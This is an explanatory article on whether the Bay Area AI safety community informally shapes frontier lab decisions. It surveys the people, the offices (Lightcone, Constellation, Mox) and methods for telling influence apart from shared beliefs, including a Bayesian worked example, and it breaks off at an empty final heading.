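# Informal influence of the Bay Area AI safety community on frontier lab decisions

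## Who is near whom, and what closeness is said to do

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have their offices in San Francisco. Many members of the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and organisers who work to prevent a catastrophe from AI) live across the bay, mostly in Berkeley. Some are friends or former colleagues of lab staff. Most are outsiders, meaning they neither work for a lab nor sit on a lab's board. These outsiders also have no formal power over a lab, because they have no contract, vote, regulatory authority or court order that could compel it. They may still have informal influence, which is the ability to change a lab's decision without formal power.

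The strongest version of the claim that the community has influence is that a small number of people decide how frontier AI gets built, and a friend they see every week can raise a worry in private before a decision is final or public. A critic in Washington or Brussels reads the announcement afterwards. One commenter under *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from about 2022, thought the case for keeping the community's main hub in the Bay Area was "totally ironclad" for readers who rank AI as the biggest threat to human survival, because the top labs were there to influence and the engineers were there to recruit. The commenter named no decision that a lab had changed. By September 2026, a version of the claim had reached the newspapers. Xataka's *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad*, a Spanish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, credits the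 network around one Berkeley office with influencing the culture of companies such as Anthropic.

Many arguments on this subject confuse influence on a company's culture with influence on its decisions. The strongest claim is that a lab made a particular decision, such as postponing a release or letting in outside testers, that it would not have made if a certain outsider had lived in another city. That claim needs evidence about a specific conversation and date, and in any given case it can turn out to be false.

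A looser version of the claim is that closeness shapes what lab staff believe. *The rise of Silicon Valley's techno religion* (2025) lists several prominent people influenced by the philosophy of the rationalists, one of the movements behind the safety community. They include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI and went on to lead safety work at a US government AI centre. This influence could matter more than any single decision, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone will weigh many later choices differently. But showing that lab leaders hold the community's ideas does not show that they got them by being near its members. A person can pick up a philosophy from a website, and Legg's company is based in London.

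The most modest version is that closeness only lets outsiders hear news before the public does, perhaps at a party, without changing what the lab does. The case of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, offers some support. He denies that he gave away company secrets. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he believes he was saying in public what AI researchers already discuss in private. If so, anyone included in those private discussions had the news first. Early information can lead to influence, because someone who hears of a plan early can object to it early, but it doesn't always do so.

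### The map

OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices are close together, and in autumn 2026 Dony Christie, a community organiser in the safety scene, chose a park between them for a picnic about slowing AI down. He told Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) that he hoped people from the two labs might meet in the middle and work out a deal. Over the afternoon, a couple of dozen guests came from start-ups, big technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups. Marketplace identified none of them as an employee of either lab.

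ES and Vaidehi, two community members who wrote a newcomers' guide in the summer of 2022, placed most of the technical safety organisations in Berkeley, about 45 minutes from San Francisco. Their list included Redwood Research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research centre at the University of California, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. The cluster has lasted, and The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* describes it as near the university campus. Antena 3's *Clădirea de birouri unde „pesimiștii AI” se adună pentru a prezice Apocalipsa*, in Romanian, reports from a single office block and quotes people from Redwood, the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

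The outsiders live closest to one another, and the labs are a train ride away. Another commenter under *Say nay to the Bay as the default* proposed that any two people living in a hub should find it physically easy to meet every week. San Francisco and Berkeley together pass this test. London, where DeepMind is based, belongs to a different hub, but effective altruists also live near DeepMind. The post cites a 2020 survey of effective altruists in which 100 of 1,163 respondents lived in the Bay Area, about 80 in London and about 50 in Oxford. That gap is smaller than talk of the Bay as the centre of everything would suggest, although the survey counted all effective altruists, not only those working on AI.

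### The people

Around 2024, only a few hundred people worked full time to avert an AI catastrophe, according to a profile republished on cur.at. Some of them advise governments or companies, and others treat safety as a set of hard mathematical problems. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the movement has historically played an "inside game", working behind the scenes, so informal influence was a strategy as well as a by-product of living nearby. Members want very different things from the labs, so a lab can usually find someone in the community who approves of its decisions. At Christie's picnic, one guest called safety an engineering problem and favoured international cooperation to slow the race, while another, who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, wanted advanced AI development to stop completely.

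Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. In an autumn 2026 explainer, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces its roots to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers in distant countries. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit their jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. The movement later turned to AI through longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to humanity's future. It matters to the labs largely through money and people. Karnofsky later founded Coefficient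 Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and he now works at Anthropic, which his wife Daniela Amodei co-founded with her brother Dario. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement, which the Trump administration began targeting in 2026.

The rationalist community grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Its members care about AI and about thinking clearly, especially about probabilities. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity, but he started out wanting to build one. According to New Statesman (2025), he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta to create a transhuman AI. The institute is now called MIRI, and Yudkowsky's most recent book, written with Nate Soares, is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

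Effective altruism and rationalism share many members and a conviction that preventing human extinction should be a top priority. ES and Vaidehi thought the overlap in Berkeley was much greater than in any other EA community. Effective altruism began with charity, and rationalism with reasoning and thinking machines. Journalists often mix them up. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* lists Yudkowsky among the well-known effective altruists, while The Standard puts him at the centre of rationalism. The radio guide also separates effective altruists from "safetyists" on the ground that the former generally pay for safety research and the latter carry it out. Karnofsky's career blurs that distinction, since he funded the work and then took a job at a lab. The confusion matters because "effective altruists influenced Anthropic" might refer to a grant or to a shared reading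 list, which are very different causes.

### Four channels

Closeness does nothing by itself. Something has to pass from one person to another, and there are four plausible routes.

One kind of closeness is friendship, including shared housing. In their guide, ES and Vaidehi describe group houses and flats of three to nine people, many with spare rooms for visitors, and monthly community dinners at two of the houses. A lab employee who expects to defend a decision over dinner might first argue against it at work. The guide describes how the safety community lives, but it gives no count of lab employees at the dinners.

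Advice is a more direct form of influence, in which someone at a lab asks an outsider what to do and then changes their plans. The order of events matters in judging whether this happened. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave the industry and sought advice from friends and safety people afterwards. Their advice may have shaped how he announced his departure, but by his account it cannot explain why he left.

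People from the safety community also take jobs at the labs, where they can raise in meetings the views they used to share by phone. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from that community. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), once worked at MIRI. Once such people join a lab, what they do there is ordinary employment, but it is an open question how much their old friends still sway them.

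The last channel is local norms, meaning what everyone nearby treats as normal. ES and Vaidehi describe a Berkeley where people were direct to the point of seeming rude, took the risk of extinction very seriously and often expected human-level AI soon. Lab staff who absorb such norms may rule out an option before anyone proposes it, which would affect the decision but leave almost no trace in the record.

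### Two rival accounts

All four channels can also carry influence from the labs to the community. A friend at a lab can reassure as well as listen. An adviser who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and a young researcher who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a stronger one. This is the basis for the opposing claim that the labs shape the community more than the community shapes them. Some support for it comes from *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a newsletter post from autumn 2026 about interviews on extinction risk that Palisade Research recorded with lab employees, mostly former ones. The post says, without documenting it, that current employees hold back mainly because of cultural pressure and sometimes for lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. If this is right, the labs' norms influence employees more than the community's norms do on the subject the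 community cares about most.

Public criticism of Anthropic is evidence that the company has not fully captured the safety community, and that the community is not getting its way with the company either. Nolan reports that prominent safety figures openly broke with Anthropic in the run-up to its stock-market listing in November 2026, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

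A sceptic would say that neither group moved the other. People who already agree become friends and colleagues, and this selection can look like influence from a distance. Anthropic's history fits this explanation well. According to the former employees Nolan interviewed, its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly. They then hired from the community that shared this worry. Anthropic may therefore adopt policies that please the Berkeley community without being influenced by it. Coxon's history fits too, since he spent his young adulthood among London's rationalists before he went to Silicon Valley.

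Selection is probably the right default explanation for why lab staff and safety people think alike. It explains timing less well, because a belief someone has held since 2021 cannot by itself explain why a lab reverses course in a particular week of 2026. Selection should also explain less as labs grow. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and a community of a few hundred full-time workers can have supplied only a fraction of them.

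### The argument about moving to the Bay

The community settled in the Bay Area for reasons other than being near the labs. The Singularity Institute moved there in February 2005, a decade before OpenAI existed. The announcement of the move, which Ruby quotes in *The SF Bay Area*, a wiki page last updated in 2020, gives the reasons as better contact with donors and the chance to find staff and collaborators. GiveWell completed its move from New York in 2013. A commenter on ES and Vaidehi's guide suggested calling this "funders' effects" instead of founders' effects. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came in 2016 and 2017, then left for the UK in 2019.

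From about 2016, members argued over whether moving to the Bay did any good. Supporters said that the Bay had the organisations worth working for and hundreds of like-minded people with whom to start new ones. CFAR's impact report for 2017 found that having moved to the Bay because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had gone up. People who move for a cause were presumably committed to it already, so the finding has a selection problem. Another argument for moving was access to information. One member whom Ruby quotes thought that conversation in person, at CFAR workshops for example, had become far more advanced than anything on the blogs.

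Critics mostly complained about what happened to people after they arrived. One wrote in 2017 that enthusiastic newcomers went quiet online and, six months later, no longer seemed like the people their friends had known. An account of a winter gathering described people who had come on the promise of a community and found a tiny number of well-connected members whom everyone else was trying to see. If access depends on a handful of people, moving to Berkeley does not bring most newcomers any closer to a lab's decisions.

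MIRI considered moving to Bellingham, in Washington state, around 2021 but quietly dropped the idea because, according to one commenter, the established community was too important to give up. *Say nay to the Bay as the default* then proposed that American effective altruism should centre itself on the East Coast, near more universities and the federal government. It made an exception for people working on AI, who it said should stay near the labs, although the community had originally come to the Bay to be near donors. One reader disputed even this exception in the comments, pointing out that DeepMind was mostly in London and that Google and Meta had spread their AI researchers across many sites.

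A more recent proposal, *There should be more AI safety hubs*, maps where North America's technical talent lives and calls for shared workspaces in cities with plenty of it but no safety hub. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in 2026 after a protest outside Anthropic's office, argues that a broader public base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals.

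## How to tell whether an outsider changed a lab's decision

People who argue for staying in the Bay assume that outsiders who live near a lab can change what it does. This is hard to check for any particular decision, because the relevant conversations happen over dinner or on the phone and nobody takes minutes. Someone who wants to know why a lab delayed a model usually has only the lab's announcement, a few interviews and perhaps a leaked message. More detailed evidence, such as the court records about the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023, is rare.

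People involved in a lab's decision have reasons to misrepresent who influenced it. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes the same problem in research on lobbying, where lobby groups claim to have had an impact and officials insist that nobody influenced them. A safety organisation's donors would like to hear that it changed a lab's decision, but the lab may have investors who would not. Yet some lobbyists play down their influence to avoid provoking opponents, and a lab accused of recklessness might be glad to credit an outside critic. Even honest witnesses misremember, often by turning unconnected events into a story.

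Outsiders can also influence a decision without talking to anyone who makes it. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where officials probably draft reforms with the farm lobby's reaction in mind. A lab's managers might likewise drop a plan because they expect the AI safety community in Berkeley to object. An outsider who seems to have lost an argument may also have prevented a worse decision.

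### Why selection looks like influence

Selection is a problem even for researchers with excellent data. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that observers who merely watch a social network cannot in general separate it from influence. ("Homophily" is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and "contagion" is influence that passes along those ties.)

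In their example, Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian jumps too. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump. Or they may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills might have made them both jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is the sensible thing to do. Holding Joey back would stop Ian from jumping only in the first case.

Now suppose Joey jumped yesterday and an observer wants to predict whether Ian will jump today. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills and, because friends tend to share tastes, that Ian does too. It therefore helps predict whether Ian will jump, even if Ian never noticed it. Unless the observer measures the shared taste, they cannot tell how much of the pattern is influence, even if they watch for longer or add a third friend.

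Timing is weak evidence of influence when the people involved already share the same concerns. Suppose a manager at a lab has worried about AI catastrophe for ten years and has friends who worry too. In March a friend calls for outside testing of new models, and in June the manager introduces it. The friend may have persuaded her, or their shared fears may have led them to the same idea three months apart. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody, and ran the simulation 5,000 times. They then applied a check that other researchers had used to detect influence, which tests whether a named friend's behavior predicts that of the person who named them better than the reverse. In about 77% of the runs, the imbalance was in the direction that real influence would produce.

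Shared surroundings can also make it look as though an outsider changed a lab's decision. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that people with social ties tend to be exposed to the same events, which can change all of them at once. If an alarming test result reaches outsiders in Berkeley and a lab in San Francisco in the same week, the outsiders may call for a delay just as the lab decides on one.

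Shalizi and Thomas describe some ways to separate influence from similarity. One is to measure the hidden trait, which here would mean finding out what lab staff believed before they met the outsider. Another, taken from a study of widowhood that compared wives with ex-wives, is to find a third person who is just as similar but could not have had any influence. For a lab, that might be a researcher in Boston who made the same proposal but knew nobody at the lab. If the lab ignored that researcher and then listened to one in Berkeley, shared beliefs alone would be a poor explanation. Comparing labs near the community with labs far from it uses the same idea.

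Their proof applies to data on who knows whom and who did what. Someone could still learn what happened in a single case by reading the messages people sent.

### Three methods from research on lobbying

One way to measure influence is to compare what a group wanted with what it got, which political scientists call preference attainment. Dür compared 19 aspects of the European Union's position in the Doha round of world trade talks with the demands of business. The method suits secretive settings because the researcher doesn't have to observe any lobbying. But a group may get what it wanted for reasons other than its influence, and its public demands may be a bargaining position. Counting successes can also mislead, because a group that wins on only a fifth of its issues may have won on all the ones it cared about.

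With labs, the bigger risk is overcounting outside influence, partly because of selection effects and partly because the community makes such varied demands that almost any decision will match one of them.

Another method is to ask participants and observers who had influence. This is fairly easy, and a well-informed person can take account of dinners and phone calls that left no documents. But it measures reputation for influence. In research on European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaign groups. Outside experts are not much more reliable, since they may repeat what everyone already believes. A survey would pick up a belief like "Anthropic listens to Berkeley" whether or not it was true.

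Process tracing means following one decision step by step and checking each link between the supposed cause and the outcome. Dür's main example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, and its part in getting the Single European Act passed in the 1980s. She pointed to the group's access to key decision-makers, to its ideas turning up in their decisions, and to the match in timing. These are reasonable to look for, but all of them could also appear if the politicians had wanted the same treaty from the start. The method works best when the researcher finds evidence that would be unlikely if the rival explanation were true.

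Process tracers also run into gaps in the record, and a strict one may treat a missing link as proof that nothing happened. They have no agreed measure of influence either. One study concluded that a forum of oil companies was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions, even though it had helped to fend off a European compensation fund for oil spills that it fiercely opposed. Dür thinks a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. He accepts the study's facts but disagrees with its definition of "influential."

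Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, and he recommends combining methods. Research on the labs has to rely mainly on process tracing, because overestimating is the likelier mistake when the people involved share so many beliefs, and too few decisions are well documented for errors to average out.

### Which evidence can settle a case

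Some evidence is much stronger than the rest. In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, Van Evera sorts evidence by how certainly an explanation predicts it and whether any other explanation predicts it too.

A "hoop test" checks something that must be true if an explanation is right. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but being in town doesn't prove him guilty. Similarly, an outsider who changed a lab's decision must have spoken before the lab decided. By Jacob Coxon's account of his resignation, his friends' advice came too late to pass this test.

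A "smoking-gun test" looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, such as a suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shot. An internal message saying that the lab dropped its release date because of a particular outsider's objection would come close. Most real cases of influence would leave no such message, so failing to find one proves little.

A few pieces of evidence, such as security film of a bank robber's face, pass both tests, but most pass neither. Van Evera calls the latter "straws in the wind", and they include nearly everything people cite about the Bay Area, such as a friendship, attendance at the same party, or a phrase that appears in both a blog post and a policy. Such evidence can add up if it comes from separate sources, but three articles that rely on the same anonymous employee count as only one piece of evidence.

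A missing document matters only if someone would probably have written it. In his 1997 book *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, Van Evera describes a dispute over whether American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War to seize the Philippines. Sceptics note that the leaders' diaries and letters never mention a plot, and believers reply that good conspirators don't keep notes. Similarly, the lack of a record of a chat at a Berkeley dinner is weak evidence that it didn't happen. A formal safety policy goes through drafts and comments, so an outsider's complete absence from that paperwork would be stronger evidence that they didn't influence it.

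Evidence that seems conclusive can also turn out to be weak. Some historians treated a belligerent meeting between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his generals in December 1912 as proof that Germany was plotting a war, while others answered that the Kaiser often said things he didn't mean. Executives also say things they don't mean, especially when thanking people, so an executive's thanks to an outsider may not show that the outsider changed a decision.

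Collier (2011) warns in *Understanding Process Tracing* that these categories depend on background assumptions, so one investigator may find a clue decisive while another finds it only suggestive. In a note added in 2019, he also stressed that rival explanations are sometimes true together. For example, lab staff may have favoured a policy for years and still have needed an outsider's argument to get it adopted.

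### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, and it makes these differences in strength visible. Imagine that a group of outsiders proposes a month of independent testing before any major release, and that a lab later adopts something similar. An investigator begins with a 20% probability that the outsiders' advice was decisive. The rule is:

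New probability = (P × A) ÷ (P × A + (1 − P) × B)

P is the starting probability, A is the chance of seeing the evidence if the advice was decisive, and B is the chance of seeing it if the advice was not decisive.

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before comparing a lab's policy with an outsider's proposal, that the outsider's advice was decisive. If it was, the policy is 90% likely to resemble the proposal. If it wasn't, a resemblance is still 60% likely, because the lab's own staff had similar ideas. Finding even a striking resemblance therefore raises the chance that the advice was decisive only slightly, from 20% to about 27% (0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48)).

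Suppose the investigator had instead found an internal email crediting the outsiders. People seldom write these things down, so such an email is only 40% likely if the advice was decisive, but it is 5% likely if the advice was not. The probability that the advice was decisive is then 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.04), or about 67%.

| Evidence, each taken alone | Chance if decisive | Chance if not | New probability |
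|---|---|---|---|
| Policy resembles the proposal | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Policy does not resemble it | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Internal email credits the outsiders | 40% | 5% | 67% |
| Thorough search finds no such email | 60% | 95% | 14% |

The strength of each piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is to be found if the outsider changed the decision than if they didn't. The resemblance is 1.5 times as likely, and the email is 8 times as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, finding both raises the probability that the outsider changed the decision from 20% to 75%.

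These numbers are invented, and in a real case they would be guesses. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) treats such probabilities as rational degrees of belief for someone with limited information. Critics have questioned how to apply the method and whether it is worth the effort, and *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) defends it. The best argument for it is that analysts have to make these judgments anyway, and using the formula makes them explicit. Bennett (2022) credits this argument to a colleague, Macartan Humphreys, in *A Seminal Achievement*.

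The 60% in this example is debatable because selection affects it. If nearly everyone at the lab already wanted outside testing, the figure might be 85%, and the resemblance would then raise the probability only from 20% to 21%. The 5% is also debatable. At a lab where people give credit freely, it might be 20%, and the probability after the email would then be 33%.

### Five questions and three verdicts

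Five questions apply to any decision that an outsider may have changed:

1. Who had contact? There should be a named outsider, a named person at the lab with some say in the decision, and a date before the decision.
2. What did the outsider ask for? A specific request is more useful than a general plea for caution, which almost any later decision could seem to satisfy.
3. What changed? This requires some idea of what the lab had planned before. A lab that announces what it always meant to do has not changed anything.
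4. What shows the cause? Drafts, messages and testimony against a witness's own interest count for much more than resemblance, timing or friendship.
5. Would it have happened at a distance? An outsider in London can change a lab's mind by email. Closeness matters only if the exchange depended on it, for instance because the two people met by chance or because the lab had ignored the same request from further away.

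The same questions work in reverse, when a lab may have changed what a safety organisation does.

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. Influence was *decisive* if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the lab would have made a materially different decision without the outsider. It was *contributory* if there is good evidence that the outsider affected the decision, perhaps its wording or date, but the lab would probably have done much the same anyway or it is unclear whether it would have. The verdict is *no influence shown* if there is no evidence beyond acquaintance, resemblance and timing. In some cases with that last verdict, an outsider will have changed the lab's mind in a private conversation that neither side ever mentioned.

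## Shared offices and venues in Berkeley and San Francisco

Since 2021 the safety community has spent millions of dollars on Bay Area offices and venues where its members can meet one another and, sometimes, people from the labs. If regular contact changes what labs do, the effect should be easier to see at these places than at private dinners, because their operators keep some records, including visitor counts and messages to donors. The operators of one office also explained at length why they feared it was doing harm.

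### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. To find out quickly whether people would use it, Lightcone rented space from the coworking company WeWork and had the office running within three weeks. Ben Pace, who helped run it, estimated that 500 to 600 people used it in all, including guests and people who came only for parties. Perhaps 100 had more or less permanent access.

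Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. The total was about $110,000 a month, or $1.3 million a year, excluding staff time. Pace thought the rent was one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had paid extra to be able to leave at short notice while it looked for a permanent home.

Lightcone admitted people whose work it respected and people in good standing with the wider movement, for instance because a major funder backed them. Pace said he relied mostly on the second criterion in the final year, so funders partly determined who met whom. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR AI, which does safety research; AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop; and a start-up called Encultured. None of them is a frontier lab, and the office mostly brought together people from outside the labs.

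In January 2023 Pace told members that it would close on 24 March.

### Why Lightcone gave it up

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, worried that the office was helping a community that might be making things worse. He had thought the office worth running because he believed the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had been doubting this for a while when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the collapse made him doubt it much more. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors.

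Much of Habryka's worry was about the labs. He believed the community and its ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said he would feel better about a world without any of the three. He also suspected that safety researchers had helped make AI profitable, for example by working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. He guessed that this method had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and drawn a great deal of investment into the field.

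He was especially uneasy about Anthropic. As he understood its plan, the company would build powerful models to have influence when AI became dangerous, and would then behave better than its rivals. He didn't think this was doomed to fail, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he could judge their character only slightly better than he had been able to judge that of FTX's leaders.

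If Habryka was right, the community had influenced the labs a great deal, mainly by making them possible. He thought that telling people about the dangers of advanced AI had mostly made them more excited about building it, whereas most discussion of informal influence assumes that outsiders push towards caution. He cited no particular conversation or decision, and he allowed for other explanations of why so many people who worried about AI had advanced it, such as their general intelligence.

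Habryka also said that several influential people had recently asked him to delete posts on LessWrong or threaten their authors with moderation. One topic of these posts was how little OpenAI seemed to care about alignment. None of the people who asked had first argued against the posts in public. He thought they were usually worried about reputation, and he didn't say whether any worked for a lab. Even so, this is first-hand testimony that people in the community tried to suppress criticism of a lab. He added that many alignment researchers had told him they thought more clearly after getting away from Berkeley or its social core. He also offered a less flattering explanation for his gloom, that his surroundings had become more professional and he missed how they used to be.

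Pace shared many of these doubts, and listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the projects that drew on the community's resources without living up to its values. He also complained that running two sites was a distraction and that it was hard to experiment with an office once people depended on it. His most useful observation was that few new projects had come out of collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. Pace was explaining a closure, which gave him some reason to dwell on failures, but he had also spent a year and a half on the office and would presumably have liked to report more successes. If he was right, much of what seemed to come from sharing an office came from friendships that predated it.

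Some users disagreed. One researcher, who had worked there during a summer training programme, estimated that they had learned alignment research more than three times as fast as they would have somewhere nobody else did it. Another pointed out that the resident organisations had raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same pool of funders, and asked what the closure was supposed to change. A third had lowered their estimate of the chance of doom from AI from 80% to between 1% and 10%, and concluded that Lightcone had done a great deal of good.

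Readers also argued over how much the community had sped up AI. One estimated about five years. Another thought there was only a 3% chance that it was more than ten years, reasoning that computing would have become cheap enough within a decade for someone else to try the same things.

Private conversations make poor evidence because even people who are trying to be candid can disagree about what was said, as Habryka and a safety researcher at DeepMind did. Habryka had claimed that DeepMind's safety work was mainly meant to make the field look legitimate. The researcher agreed that this was true of a fair part of the work and defended it, but called it "pretty wild" to describe all of it that way. Habryka replied that he had got the idea from their own conversations, in which he remembered the researcher saying that nearly all the work was about convincing colleagues at DeepMind that the problem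 was real. The researcher thought Habryka had misunderstood.

### Lighthaven and FAR Labs

Lightcone continued to provide space for meeting in person. It had already bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, with a loan of about $16 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and it turned the hotel into a venue called Lighthaven. When a reader later asked how this differed from the office that Lightcone had regretted, its staff replied that charging for most things at Lighthaven made people less sycophantic. Lighthaven also mostly hosted events and programmes, some for neighbouring communities, and gave permanent space to only 10 or 20 people, including Lightcone's own team.

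A venue like this is probably better than a shared office for contact with the labs. Lab employees already have offices, so they are more likely to come to Berkeley for a weekend conference than to work there every day.

FAR AI, one of the organisations that had to leave Lightcone's office, opened its own coworking space, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month Lightcone's closed. In late 2023, FAR AI said that FAR Labs had about 30 members, most from four organisations, and that it hoped to reach 40 or 50. The space ran at cost or at a slight loss. The reader who doubted that the closure would change much seems to have been right, at least for FAR AI.

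### Constellation

The largest of these places is Constellation, a research centre on four floors of an office building in downtown Berkeley, near a train station. Its advertisement for a building manager, *Site Operations Lead*, lists more than 100 attendees a week from dozens of organisations, and hundreds of other researchers who make shorter visits each year. A version of the advertisement on the job board The Impact Job, *Constellation Institute*, gives the weekly figure as more than 200. Both figures come from Constellation. Members get lunch and dinner, which gives people from different organisations a reason to sit together.

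Like Lightcone, Constellation depends on the community's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy supported Constellation in June 2023 and later recommended another $3.2 million, according to its *Constellation general support*. Constellation's interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, used to work for Open Philanthropy.

Most of the people who praise Constellation on its website work outside the labs. They include Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Sevilla said that every lunch there led to rich discussions about AI's future.

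Constellation's clearest connection to the labs is through fellowships, which pay people to do research for a few months under a more experienced adviser. It runs its own, called Astra, and lists the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship among those its staff support. Peter Wallich, one of the managers, provides research management to Anthropic's fellows, according to his MIT biography. He previously worked for the British government, where he dealt with the labs on voluntary safety commitments. Another staff member, Henry Sleight, was an Astra fellow under Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic.

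These arrangements put people connected with the labs in regular contact with outsiders. They also mean that Constellation provides services to companies its members might want to criticise. That could make its staff more careful about what they say, although nothing on record shows that it has.

The evidence of a formal tie to OpenAI is weaker. One page of Constellation's website lists the company as part of its network since 2025. The same page contains mock Latin filler text and two entries for a "James Smith" with no job title or employer, so the OpenAI entry may also be a placeholder.

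Constellation also tries to reach people with formal power through its Senior Briefings Program, which brings senior decision-makers to Berkeley to learn about the risks of AI from researchers. The staff describe these visitors as coming from "the wider world", which suggests officials and other leaders more than lab executives. A legislator persuaded by the briefings could compel a lab to act, which the researchers cannot do. Constellation does not name the visitors or report what they did afterwards.

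### The newspaper account

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal described Constellation as the physical centre of a network of people worried about extinction. Xataka, summarising the report in Spanish, calls Constellation the headquarters of the people who talk most about an AI apocalypse. Its evidence that the network influenced Anthropic is mostly that many of the company's founders and early employees, including the Amodeis, came from the network. Xataka quotes Constellation's mission statement but nobody who works there.

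Constellation began too late to have shaped the views Anthropic's founders held when they left OpenAI. Anthropic was already operating in 2021, and in October 2022 Habryka was still describing Constellation as new. The community may have formed the founders' views earlier and somewhere else, and the office could still have influenced employees who joined later.

Ynet's Hebrew article *אפילו המפתחים מפחדים* summarises a Journal investigation into how effective altruism shaped Anthropic's safety culture. It reports that some early employees looked into buying remote land in the United States to escape to if the technology got out of control. These employees clearly took the danger seriously, but they went on building the technology, and Ynet observes that such fears have not stopped the race between the companies. A lab's staff can share almost all of the community's beliefs without making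 the decisions that many community members want.

### Closer to the labs

Mox is a community space on Mission Street in San Francisco, on the same side of the bay as OpenAI and Anthropic. In a planning document for 2026, Mox lists several things a thriving safety scene in the city might do. One is to connect lab employees with people in AI safety through workshops, happy hours and karaoke. Another is to build an "independent counterweight to labs", with protest organising and an independent research hub.

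These two aims may interfere with each other. A lab employee who might enjoy the karaoke could hesitate to visit a building where people are planning a protest outside their office. But if a venue avoided upsetting lab staff, they might hear little there that they hadn't already heard at work. Habryka wrote in October 2022 that the community should probably try to delay AI, and that doing so would likely mean conflict with the companies.

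Mox originally hoped that lab employees would use the space on nights and weekends, but admits in its planning document that it is "not doing a great job" of this. It gives no figures, but people who run a venue have little reason to invent such a failure. Being in San Francisco was evidently not enough to attract lab employees. Mox notes that it is in a run-down area and out of walking distance of many labs, and it is considering a move. It also reports that METR was considering offices in the financial district to be very close to the major labs. METR would have little reason to pay for those offices if the short train ride from Berkeley made no difference.

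Dony Christie's picnic in the park between the two labs' offices was a cheaper attempt at the same thing. He called it a "microcosm" of the cooperation he wanted to see. The guests whom Marketplace interviewed had already made major changes in their lives because of AI risk. One of them, Matthew Khoriaty, had recently turned down an Amazon job paying nearly $200,000 a year to take a safety fellowship at a third of the salary. Even if lab employees had come, few could have committed their company to a slowdown.

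### What the offices have produced

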